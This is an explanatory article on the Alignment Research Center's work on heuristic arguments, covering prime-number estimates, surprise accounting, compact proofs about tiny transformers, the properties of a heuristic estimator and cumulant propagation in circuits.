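# Heuristic arguments, surprise accounting and the no-coincidence conjecture

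## What is a heuristic argument, and why would one want it for a neural network?

A heuristic argument is step-by-step reasoning that ends in a best estimate instead of a proof. The person making it assumes that the things under study are unrelated, except where someone has pointed out a connection. Number theorists and physicists have long reasoned this way, mostly without writing down rules for it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has been trying to write those rules since 2022. ARC works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It hopes that heuristic arguments, which it also calls "heuristic explanations", can explain how neural networks behave. These are the programs behind current AI, and their workings depend on billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process.

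### Two estimates about prime numbers

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) estimates how many there are below a large number N, following an earlier presentation by the mathematician Terence Tao. By the prime number theorem, a whole number x picked at random between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The same is true of x+2. Since we start out knowing nothing about how these two events are related, we treat them as independent, like two separate coin flips, and multiply their probabilities to get 1/ln²N. Across all N candidates, this gives about N/ln²N twin primes. For N equal to one million, the estimate is 5,239 pairs.

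The same steps can be applied to x and x+1. Each is prime with probability about 1/ln N, and if nothing is known about how they are related, the estimate is again N/ln²N, or 5,239 pairs below a million. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, and the only even prime is 2, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Taking this into account lowers the estimate from 5,239 to 1.

Both calculations use the *presumption of independence* as their default step. Given estimates for two quantities X and Y and no information that relates them, one takes the average of their product to be the product of their averages, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. Any regularity that makes the true answer depart from this default is *structure*, and a small example is that every second number is even. Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument is *defeasible*, meaning that pointing out structure can overturn its conclusion without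 exposing a mistake in the earlier steps.

The evenness remark also applies to twin primes, where it raises the estimate. If x is a prime larger than 2, then x+2 is odd, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a random number. The other small primes partly offset this. A random number is divisible by 3 one time in three, but a prime x larger than 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then x+2 is divisible by 3. The chance that x+2 is not divisible by 3 is therefore 1/2 instead of 2/3, which multiplies the estimate by 3/4. For a general odd prime p the factor is p(p−2)/(p−1)². The product of these factors is 0.660..., the twin prime constant C₂, and with the doubling the estimate becomes 2C₂N/ln²N, about 30% above the first guess.

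That estimate gives about 6,900 pairs below a million, while the true count is 8,169. Most of the remaining gap comes from using 1/ln N for every x, although smaller numbers are prime more often. Summing 2C₂/ln²x over the whole range instead gives about 8,250. Each improvement came from noticing one more fact and including it in the estimate. Hardy and Littlewood conjectured that no further correction matters as N grows, and the counts agree so far.

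### Chance and undiscovered structure

Christiano and colleagues distinguish two reasons an estimate like this can be wrong. One is chance. Between 10,000 and 10,100, each pair has roughly one chance in a hundred of being a twin prime, so the interval should contain about one, and finding none or two would not be very surprising. (It contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.) The heuristic argument quantifies this kind of uncertainty because it gives a spread of likely counts as well as the average.

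A heuristic argument doesn't include an estimate of the probability that overlooked structure makes it wrong. Suppose we ignore the fact that one of x and x+1 is always even. The expected number of pairs then grows without limit as N grows, and if we treat the pairs as independent, there are infinitely many with probability 1. That conclusion is false, and the probability of 1 means only that it could not fail by chance if the assumptions held.

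A proof removes both doubts but takes more work. Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, reported that Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, had used an AI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The bound had stood at 246 from 2014 until the summer of 2026. Su told Han that current methods hit a structural barrier well before the gap reaches 2. The heuristic argument that infinitely many pairs of primes are 2 apart takes a few lines, because it uses only the connections that people have noticed, while a proof has to rule out all the others.

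In a heuristic argument in ARC's sense, the only step that is not an ordinary deduction is a suitably generalised presumption of independence. This excludes extrapolating from observed cases, such as counting twin primes up to a trillion and expecting the pattern to continue. It also excludes judging a formula by how it looks, such as doubting a theorem because the constant 3.14158 appears where π ought to be. Christiano and colleagues accept that such reasoning has force, but they do not use it in their own arguments. From a random sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without formal rules nobody can say how often an equally convincing argument would lead to a false conclusion.

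### From primes to circuits and networks

The method also works on physical and computational systems. Suppose 15 balls are placed at random on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. How likely is it that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds? Calculating the exact distribution through all the collisions is infeasible, but the calculation becomes easy if we treat the positions and velocities of different balls as independent. After twenty seconds, each ball is then almost equally likely to be on either half, so the answer is about 50%.

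Another of their examples is SHA-256, a widely used hash function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. It is a *Boolean circuit*, a fixed arrangement of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT) through which bits pass from input to output. We can estimate how likely it is that some 256-bit input produces all zeros by going through the gates one by one and treating each gate's inputs as independent. Under this assumption, practically every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a given input produces 256 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one of them works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. ARC often works with Boolean circuits because they are simple and many mathematical claims can be restated as claims about what a circuit outputs.

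A neural network is also a very large circuit, with numbers on its wires instead of bits. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by *weights*, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network's errors on a large set of examples become small. Anyone who has the weights can carry out every step of the trained network's computation.

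Many questions about a network concern an *average over inputs*. Suppose we draw inputs x at random from some distribution, and let f(x) be the result of interest. If f(x) is 1 when the network answers correctly and 0 when it does not, the average of f is the network's accuracy. If f(x) is the size of the error, the average is the *loss*, which training reduces. The usual way to estimate such an average is *sampling*, which means drawing many inputs, running the network on each and averaging the results. Sampling works for any network, and the estimate's typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so quadrupling the runs halves it. But sampling can miss rare events. Something that happens once in a million inputs will probably not appear in the first hundred thousand. Sampling also doesn't show why the average has the value it does.

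### What ARC wants to explain

*Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 announcement, describes a gap between what people can measure about large neural networks and what they can explain. For example, GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, solves a high fraction of mathematics problems generated at random from some simple distribution. People can measure that fraction, but nobody can derive it from the model's weights. Christiano holds that people have closed nearly every gap of this sort in mathematics and physics. If billiard balls crowd to one side of the table, or a search procedure succeeds 99% of the time when the first analysis predicted 1%, researchers look for what the analysis left out, and eventually prediction and result agree. He writes that there seems to be no hope of this for large neural networks any time soon.

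The low loss of a trained network is surprising, since a network with random weights has a far higher loss. Information theory measures surprise in *bits*, and an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) of them. One fair coin landing heads carries 1 bit, and ten heads in a row carry 10. If a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions without a mistake, the surprise is 1,000 bits, because blind guessing would succeed once in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts. A good explanation reduces the surprise. For example, if someone expects 5,239 pairs of neighbouring numbers below a million to both be prime, finding only one such pair carries about 7,500 bits of surprise. Noticing that every second number is even reduces this to zero.

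ARC wants an explanation of this kind for a whole network, in a form that a program can use. The nearest existing model is the *proof verifier*, an efficient program that checks whether a supposed proof of a formal statement is valid. Checking is quick even if the proof took years to find. ARC is looking for a similar program, which it calls a *heuristic estimator*, that would read a description of a network and a heuristic argument explaining its structure, and return an estimate. The argument is a string of symbols, written π, which ARC also calls the advice.

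A heuristic argument doesn't have to be understandable to people. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows for explanations as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible. Most researchers in mechanistic interpretability, by contrast, take networks apart to find components that a person can make sense of. ARC's reason, given in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, is that it does not think it safe to assume people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

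Christiano wants heuristic arguments for neural networks because if we don't know why a network works, we also don't know when it will stop working. We can't predict which change in its inputs will break it, or tell from its internal activity when it has gone wrong. A proof about its behaviour would be better, but ARC regards proof as out of reach for large networks, because it would have to bound every incidental interaction between the parts. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* instead proposes presuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and looking for structure thoroughly enough that the conclusion holds up. Missing some structure can make the conclusion wrong. For example, treating the primality of x and x+1 as independent would lead us to expect infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes, because it ignores the fact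 that one of the two numbers is always even.

### How the project developed

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. A visitor recalled in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the group had a reputation for unusually theoretical work. Its first major publication listed approaches to getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, most of which ARC has since dropped. Christiano's 2022 paper with Neyman and Xu posed the problem of formalising heuristic arguments but did not solve it. Jacob Hilton's post of June 25, 2024 introduced surprise accounting, a way of scoring an explanation in bits. Later that year, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* still described surprise accounting as an informal framework with many details missing.

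In February 2025 ARC stated a precise conjecture about circuits, based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. The same year, it took up the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC used to call such estimates heuristic and now usually calls them *mechanistic*. It has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's account from 2026, gives the working rule that one should never assume the cases one has not examined resemble the cases one has. The clearest success so far is for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that beat sampling without running the network, for a simple type of layered network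 with wide layers. Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights.

Christiano had meanwhile left to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He returned as ARC's executive director in 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. By November Christiano had also joined OpenAI's board, and Patel (2026), introducing his interview *Paul Christiano*, still described him as ARC's head. When he returned, Christiano described two bets that ARC is making. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that such explanations can be found for neural networks without much more effort than training took, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

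## Why not simply prove what a network will do?

A proof about a network's behaviour would be more useful than a best estimate, so ARC's approach makes sense only if such proofs are infeasible. ARC funded an experiment to test their limits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained networks small enough for a person to work out how they operate, then proved guarantees about the networks' accuracy in 102 different ways.

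### A network that picks the largest number

The networks are very small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer and about 8,300 weights each. Each receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them, each from different random starting weights, and on average they answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

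The researchers worked out how one network does the task by examining its weights, then confirmed the finding with measurements on all 151. The network gives each of the four numbers a score that rises steadily with the number's size. It converts the scores into shares of *attention* that add up to one, and a number gets about 3.4 times the share of a number one smaller. It then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares, so it nearly always picks the largest. The weights also have small effects that this method doesn't use. For example, the scores depend slightly on the order of the numbers, but removing that dependence left the average accuracy practically unchanged, at 99.93%.

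### What each proof costs and guarantees

Each proof gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy. It consists of a program that calculates the bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any weights. The calculation makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measured length by counting arithmetic operations. They call a proof compact if checking it takes little computation.

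A proof about a network doesn't require understanding it. If the input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, running the network on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) and counting the correct answers proves its exact accuracy. But each extra number in the input makes this brute-force proof more than 64 times longer. Checking only half the inputs halves the work, but the proof can then guarantee at most 50% accuracy, because the network might fail on all the rest. Understanding the network helps if it gives a better guarantee for the same amount of work.

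The first saving uses only the fact that the network finds its answer by attending to a single number. The output is a weighted average over the input numbers, so if the network still answers correctly with any one smaller number repeated several times, it also answers correctly with any mixture of them. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence (which affects all the scores) and one other. The number of such combinations is on the order of 64 cubed, hence the name "cubic proof".

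Sub-cubic proofs are even shorter and can't check every combination of three numbers. They use the fact that the attention a number gets depends almost entirely on its size. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so the proofs group them together and always assume the most harmful one. The table gives the average guarantee over the 151 networks, whose true accuracy is 99.92%.

| Proof | Operations to check it | Guaranteed accuracy |
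|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, computing only the main pattern in the attention scores exactly | 2²² (about 4 million) | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of what that pattern leaves out | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 31.6% |

The last three proofs cost about the same here because the networks are so small. The differences between them would matter in larger ones.

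The cubic proof needs far less computation than brute force on longer inputs. With 20 numbers instead of four, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees an accuracy of at least 88.4%, while the true accuracy is about 99.5%, as estimated by random testing.

The guarantees also depend on how well the explanation fits the network. Some of the sub-cubic proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern, "larger numbers score higher". Gross and colleagues found that the more closely a network followed this pattern, the better its guarantee, even among proofs of the same length.

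### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, which are tables of weights. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and found that the remainders looked like random noise. In the network they studied most closely, the error from multiplying the four remainders together shifts the gap between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85. Going from one number to the next larger one raises the score by about 7, so the error is harmless.

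A proof that multiplies out the matrices can establish this. A shorter proof has to avoid some of that work, so it considers the remainders separately and assumes that they combine in the worst possible way. The tightest such bound the researchers found was 5.67, and it still multiplies some of the matrices. Multiplying together the most that each of the four remainders can stretch a vector gives about 43, equivalent to six steps in the size of a number. The standard measure of a matrix's size that takes the least computation gives 2,732. That is several times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that used it could not rule out the network choosing any number.

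The researchers also replaced the entries of the remainders with random numbers of the same spread. In 100 trials, the largest error averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. This random estimate was much closer to the true value of 1.85 than any of the bounds that take little compute. But the true value is about four standard deviations above the random average, which suggests that some structure remains. The errors are larger where the numbers are larger. Gross and colleagues suggest that training didn't remove this pattern because a large maximum is usually further from the runner-up, so a little noise does less damage there. A heuristic argument could start from the random estimate and raise it once someone had pointed out the pattern.

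In a deeper network, the worst-case errors of one layer feed into the next and grow again. Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that error terms take up essentially the whole length of these proofs, while the calculation for the idealised network takes up very little. He also said that multiplying out the matrices is feasible even in large networks, unless there are non-linear functions between them. With such functions present, a proof has to consider all the ways they might interact, which can take as much work as running the network on every input.

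The Alignment Research Center concludes that a lack of structure is generally hard to prove. Nobody has proved that one in ten of the decimal digits of π is a zero, although treating the digits as random gives that answer immediately. It is also easy to predict, but hard to prove, that the output of some hash functions looks random, or that a gas in a formal physical model spreads through a room. These estimates are easy because no structure is apparent, but a proof would have to rule out every structure that could make them wrong.

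Interpretability researchers face this problem when they study part of a network. Some networks that recognise images contain a unit in an early layer that responds to curves and feeds a curve-detecting unit in a later layer through a small grid of weights. The natural explanation is that the later unit detects curves because the earlier one does, but the grid alone doesn't prove this, because the later unit also receives signals from other units. One of those might be an "anti-curve detector" that cancels the signal, and a proof would have to rule this out. Researchers reasonably assume that no such unit exists unless somebody finds one, and a heuristic argument would use the same assumption.

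### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of a network of the same design. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) estimated the *soft accuracy* of a version that takes ten distinct numbers. Soft accuracy is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer.

Wu's program takes each possible correct answer in turn and follows the network's calculation step by step. At each step it records the distribution of values as ten averages, one for each tenth. It can work out the distribution of the attention scores directly from the weights. The shares of attention depend on how the scores of the nine smaller numbers compare with the score of the largest, and the program assumes that those scores are independent of each other. It also assumes independence when it adds up the contributions to the output.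 A proof would have to consider the worst combination in both cases.

The program took about three seconds to estimate a soft accuracy of 99.992%, and the true value was 99.990%. The cubic proof for inputs of ten numbers guarantees 91.4% accuracy on average, for networks that are right 99.88% of the time. These results aren't strictly comparable, because Gross and colleagues allowed repeated numbers and counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities.

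An almost perfect network is an easy test, since an estimator that missed every source of error would also give an answer of nearly 100%. In a more informative test, Wu made 100 damaged networks by adding random noise to every weight, then compared the estimates with the results of running each network on 10,000 inputs. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. That error is fairly small, but overestimates matter most for safety, and a valid proof can't produce one.

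Wu's program also multiplies out the matrices in full, so the computation it needs, like the cubic proof's, grows with the cube of the range of numbers. It shows that estimating errors gives a much closer answer than bounding them when both methods use this much computation. It doesn't show that an estimate would stay accurate with the smaller amounts of computation at which the guarantees fall to 70% or 30%. Wu suspected that the explanation was too elaborate to do well under ARC's method of scoring explanations in bits. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), developed the idea into a family of methods that track a network's internal activity over a whole distribution of inputs.

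### Ways to keep the proofs

A proof can sometimes avoid assuming the worst case. *Using the probabilistic method to bound the performance of toy transformers* considers a long input made up of many 62s and a single 63. The 63 gets more attention than any one 62, but together the 62s can outweigh it, and the network then answers wrongly. Such inputs are extremely rare, and if the input numbers are drawn independently, a standard inequality from probability theory limits how often they occur. The result is still a proof, because we know the inputs are independent from how they are generated. This argument does not apply to the noise in the weights, because the weights are fixed numbers produced by training and nobody has shown that they are unrelated.

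Gross's preferred solution is to change the network. He told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger networks, but that he didn't expect compact proofs about deployed language models unless their developers retrained them for the purpose. Projects he was advising tried to train away the noise that does nothing. Noise that is a side effect of something useful elsewhere in the network is harder to remove. For example, a network may store many concepts as directions in a high-dimensional space. Random directions in such a space are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the concepts interfere little. Proving that the interference is small requires comparing every pair of directions, unless someone has arranged them systematically so that a shorter argument covers them all.

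Gross also described a plan for language models that uses a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to describe the first one's activity in all its layers as a combination of a few recognisable features. The proof would calculate how the model would perform if that description were exact, and then bound the difference between description and model. This requires checking how each pair of features interacts, so the computation grows with the square of the number of features. Gross acknowledged that the method might need as much computation as brute force. By then he mainly saw compact proofs as a way to measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which compares standards for judging explanations in interpretability, includes them because a precise and simple explanation produces a tight guarantee and a short proof.

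Both proofs and heuristic arguments require someone to find the structure in a network first, which is difficult even when the network is tiny. According to ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, researchers can't yet easily fully understand a model with a few hundred parameters.

### Does cheap proof-writing solve the problem?

AI systems are making proofs easier to write. In early 2025 Gross told Filan that the leading models were already basically good enough to write proofs that ordinary programs behave as intended, and that extending this to large programs was mostly an engineering problem. Such a proof has traditionally been 10 to 100 times as long as the program, but its length matters much less when a machine writes it. It might therefore seem that AI could also write the proofs about neural networks that ARC considers unworkable.

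But the measurements above leave out the work of writing a proof. Gross calls a proof compact if it is quick to check, however long it took to find. The sub-cubic proofs show how large that work can be. They use a table of how far below the maximum the other numbers must be for the network to be reliably right. Computing this table in the obvious way takes longer than the whole brute-force proof, but only storing and checking it counts towards the length. An AI system that could write proofs with no effort would still be limited to the proofs that exist, and a brute-force proof of 2¹⁴⁸ operations is too long for any computer to check.

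Making proofs easier to write could still help if people have overlooked short, tight ones. A small team devised the 102 strategies and could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying the chosen number to the output. An automated search might do better there. The noise is a less promising target because Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. But this is a conjecture, and a machine's proof wouldn't have to be readable.

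Software is also easier to prove things about. According to Gross, proofs about programs are long and tedious, with very many cases, but little in them is difficult. Programmers usually write a program to have the property being proved, whereas a trained network's weights include a great deal that nobody intended and that happens not to matter.

For these reasons Gross would rather prove things about what AI systems produce than about the systems themselves. For a critical application, a general model could write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is safe. Filan objected that many critical jobs, such as landing aircraft and directing air traffic, still rely on people because nobody has written a program that does them as well. Gross replied that future proof-writing systems might be powerful enough to change this. If a network did have to do such a job, he would simplify the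 network, work out its principles, and have an AI system write a new version that follows them and is easier to verify. That plan again depends on someone first explaining how the network works.

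## What would a program that evaluates heuristic arguments look like?

Wu's program estimates the accuracy of one network design, and Wu decided by hand which quantities it should treat as independent. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues asked whether a single program could evaluate any heuristic argument written in a formal language. They listed the properties that such a program, called a heuristic estimator, should have, but did not know of any program that had them all.

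### From checking proofs to revising estimates

A proof verifier reports that a supposed proof establishes a statement, refutes it, or is invalid. It gets no information about the statement from an invalid proof, so it gives a strong but incomplete argument for the twin prime conjecture the same result as nonsense.

A heuristic estimator reads a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, written Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). X could be the number of twin primes below a million, or the fraction of inputs for which a circuit outputs 1. To estimate the probability that a statement is true, we let X be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The estimator has to return a default when it has no arguments, and this default can be very poor. For example, a program could treat "every number has this property" as a long list of independent claims and multiply their probabilities, which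 would give almost every such statement a probability of zero.

The estimator doesn't look for arguments itself, so its answers are only as good as the arguments it receives. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any are calculated, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so the default estimate for the twenty digits is 90. Suppose the estimator then receives a proof that the first digit is 5, which shows that 101 lies between 10.049875² and 10.049876². Its estimate should rise to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the second digit is 4 brings the estimate back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it is 78, the exact sum.

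Each proof in this example changes only the digit it is about, whereas sampling generalizes to terms it hasn't checked. If 1,000 randomly chosen terms of an enormous sum all equal 7, sampling predicts that the other terms are about 7 too. The estimator that Christiano and colleagues want would correct those 1,000 terms and leave the rest at their default until it was given an argument explaining why they equal 7. Their definition alone doesn't rule out a program that samples, so they also require the estimator to be *deductive*, meaning that it reasons only from how X is defined.

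### Why the estimator needs a set of arguments

A verifier needs only one valid proof to settle a question. The estimator has to combine heuristic arguments, because none of them settles the question and two good ones can point to different answers.

Suppose a manager wants to assign three people to three jobs. Anna can do all three jobs, Ben can do the first two, and Carla can do only the first. Only one assignment works, with Carla on the first job, Ben on the second and Anna on the third. With hundreds of people and jobs, counting the assignments that work would be infeasible, so we would need an estimate.

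Six of the nine pairings of a person with a job are possible, or two thirds. There are six ways to assign the jobs, and each requires three pairings to be possible. If we treat the pairings as independent, we expect 6 × (2/3)³ = 1.78 working assignments. Someone might then point out that Anna can do all three jobs, Ben two and Carla one, which changes the estimate to 6 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1.33. Someone else might point out that three people can do the first job, two the second and one the third, which also gives 1.33.

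Each of these arguments lowers the original estimate by a quarter, so an estimator that used only one would return 1.33 and ignore the information found only in the other. In their 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues combine such corrections by treating them as unrelated, which is the presumption of independence again. Applying both gives 1.78 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 1, which is exactly right here, though the method is generally only approximate.

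Combining arguments can introduce errors. The 2022 paper uses a similar method to estimate the total weight of all routes that visit every point of a network once. For many random networks, the combined estimate was better than either of its two inputs. But when a few links were much heavier than the rest, it was worse than the crudest estimate, which uses only the average link weight. Christiano and colleagues traced the problem to a correlation that their combination had ignored. Correcting for it usually made the combined estimate better than either input again.

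### Six properties of a good estimator

The 2022 paper lists six properties that a heuristic estimator should have. In the table, Π stands for any collection of arguments, and a, b and c are ordinary numbers.

| Property | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Constants | Ẽ(c, Π) = c | The estimate of a known number is that number. |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY, Π) = a·Ẽ(X, Π) + b·Ẽ(Y, Π) | The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates. |
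| Respect for proofs | If there is a proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument π* such that Ẽ(X, π*, Π) ≥ 0 for every Π | Other arguments can't override a proof. |
| Independence of irrelevant arguments | Ẽ(X, π*, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π) if π* is irrelevant to X | Irrelevant arguments change nothing. |
| Repetition and order | Ẽ(X, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π′) if Π and Π′ contain the same arguments | Repeating or rearranging arguments changes nothing. |
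| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY, Π) = Ẽ(X, Π)·Ẽ(Y, Π) if nothing in Π relates X and Y | Quantities count as unrelated until an argument relates them. |

The constants and linearity properties make estimates behave like averages. For example, the estimated number of twin primes below two million has to equal the estimate for the first million plus the estimate for the second. The constants property only covers numbers that are already written out, so an estimator doesn't have to return 4 for 2 × 2 until it is given an argument that carries out the multiplication.

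Respect for proofs makes heuristic arguments at least as powerful as proofs. If someone proves that X lies between 3 and 5, then X − 3 and 5 − X can't be negative, so by linearity the estimate of X must also lie between 3 and 5. Similarly, if someone proves that two quantities are equal, the estimator must give them the same estimate.

The properties about irrelevant and repeated arguments prevent anyone from changing an estimate without adding information. But the property about irrelevant arguments is informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant. The presumption of independence is also informal, because it depends on whether the arguments give any reason to think X and Y are related. None of the six properties requires every new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because even valid arguments can mislead.

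A rule can seem sensible and still break some of these properties. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest proven bounds. This rule respects proofs, and repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimate. Now let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The rule returns 1/2 for each. The product AB is also 0 or 1, so the rule returns 1/2 for it too, although the presumption of independence gives 1/4.

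The midpoint rule also violates linearity. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they always add up to 1. But the rule estimates each as 1/2, so its estimates add up to 2.

Christiano and colleagues also propose testing an estimator on informal arguments that experts already find convincing. For example, it should be possible to formalize the twin prime argument so that the estimator returns roughly the Hardy–Littlewood figure. The estimate should then stay close to that figure whatever other arguments people add. Any large change would be a major discovery in number theory, so an argument that caused one would probably be spurious. A program could pass any fixed list of such tests by storing the answers, so ARC planned to keep a large set of test cases private.

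### Estimating the output of a circuit

Formalising all of mathematical practice at once is very ambitious, so the 2022 paper suggests starting with Boolean circuits. The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 when each input bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The simplest method, which also gave the SHA-256 estimate, treats each gate's two inputs as independent. If they are 1 with probabilities p and q, an AND gate outputs 1 with probability pq, and an OR gate with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). In the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), each inner gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so the method gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the whole circuit. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1.

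The method goes wrong because both inner gates use x₂. An argument that includes this fact lets us consider the two values of x₂ separately. When x₂ is 0, the circuit outputs 0. When x₂ is 1, the inner gates output x₁ and x₃, which are independent, so the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, the correct probability.

Sharing an input can also make the estimate too high. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a three-input circuit ending in an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Those two inputs come from AND gates, and the method estimates that each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8. It then estimates that the XOR gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. But the AND gates share an input, so they agree more often than independent gates would. The circuit outputs 1 for only two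 of the eight possible inputs, or 25%.

Arguments about larger circuits should work the same way. Suppose an argument proves that a circuit outputs 1 only when ten intermediate bits are all 1, and that each is 1 half the time. If the argument doesn't relate the bits to each other, the estimate should be about 2⁻¹⁰, or one in 1,024. If a second argument then proves that two of the bits are almost always equal, they count as one bit, and the estimate should double to about one in 512.

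How the estimator should handle partial information is less obvious. An argument might describe only how x₁, x₂ and x₃ are related in pairs, and the estimator would then have to guess how often all three are 1. Christiano and colleagues think that generalising the presumption of independence in this way is the largest difficulty in formalising heuristic arguments.

### Tracking correlations with cumulants

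The appendix of the 2022 paper proposes a partial answer for *arithmetic circuits*, whose wires carry ordinary numbers and whose gates add or multiply them. The inputs are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and the task is to estimate the average output.

The crudest method, *mean propagation*, tracks only the mean of each wire. It adds the means at an addition gate, which is always correct, and multiplies them at a multiplication gate, which is correct only if the two inputs are uncorrelated. Suppose a circuit computes (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) from inputs z₁ and z₂. The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so mean propagation gives 0. But both factors contain z₂, so they tend to be large together, and the true mean is above 0.

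*Covariance* measures this tendency. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the average of their product minus the product of their averages. *Covariance propagation* tracks covariances as well as averages. The two factors share the term z₂, and the covariance of z₂ with itself is its variance, 1. Covariance propagation therefore gives 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, the correct average.

Covariances can also correct the estimate for the circuit of AND gates, because an AND gate multiplies two bits that are each 0 or 1. Each inner gate multiplies x₂, which has a variance of 1/4, by another bit with an average of 1/2, so the covariance between the two inner gates is 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. Adding this to the first estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. Pointing out the shared input amounts to telling the program to include this covariance.

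Some relationships involve three or more quantities and don't show up in any pair. Let X and Y be the results of two fair coin flips, each counted as +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. But any two determine the third, because XYZ always equals 1.

*Cumulants* extend means and covariances to such cases. The cumulant of a single quantity, κ(X), is its mean, and the cumulant of two quantities, κ(X, Y), is their covariance. The cumulant of three quantities is what remains of the average of their product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances account for:

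κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − κ(X, Y)E[Z] − κ(X, Z)E[Y] − κ(Y, Z)E[X]

In the coin example every term after E[XYZ] is zero, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. In general, cumulants are defined so that we can get the average of a product of n quantities by listing every way of dividing them into groups, multiplying the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adding up the results.

*Cumulant propagation* goes through the circuit gate by gate and calculates the cumulants of each new wire from those of earlier wires. It treats any cumulant it isn't tracking as zero. For two quantities, this is the ordinary presumption of independence, and for three it amounts to assuming that they have no three-way relationship beyond what the pairs imply.

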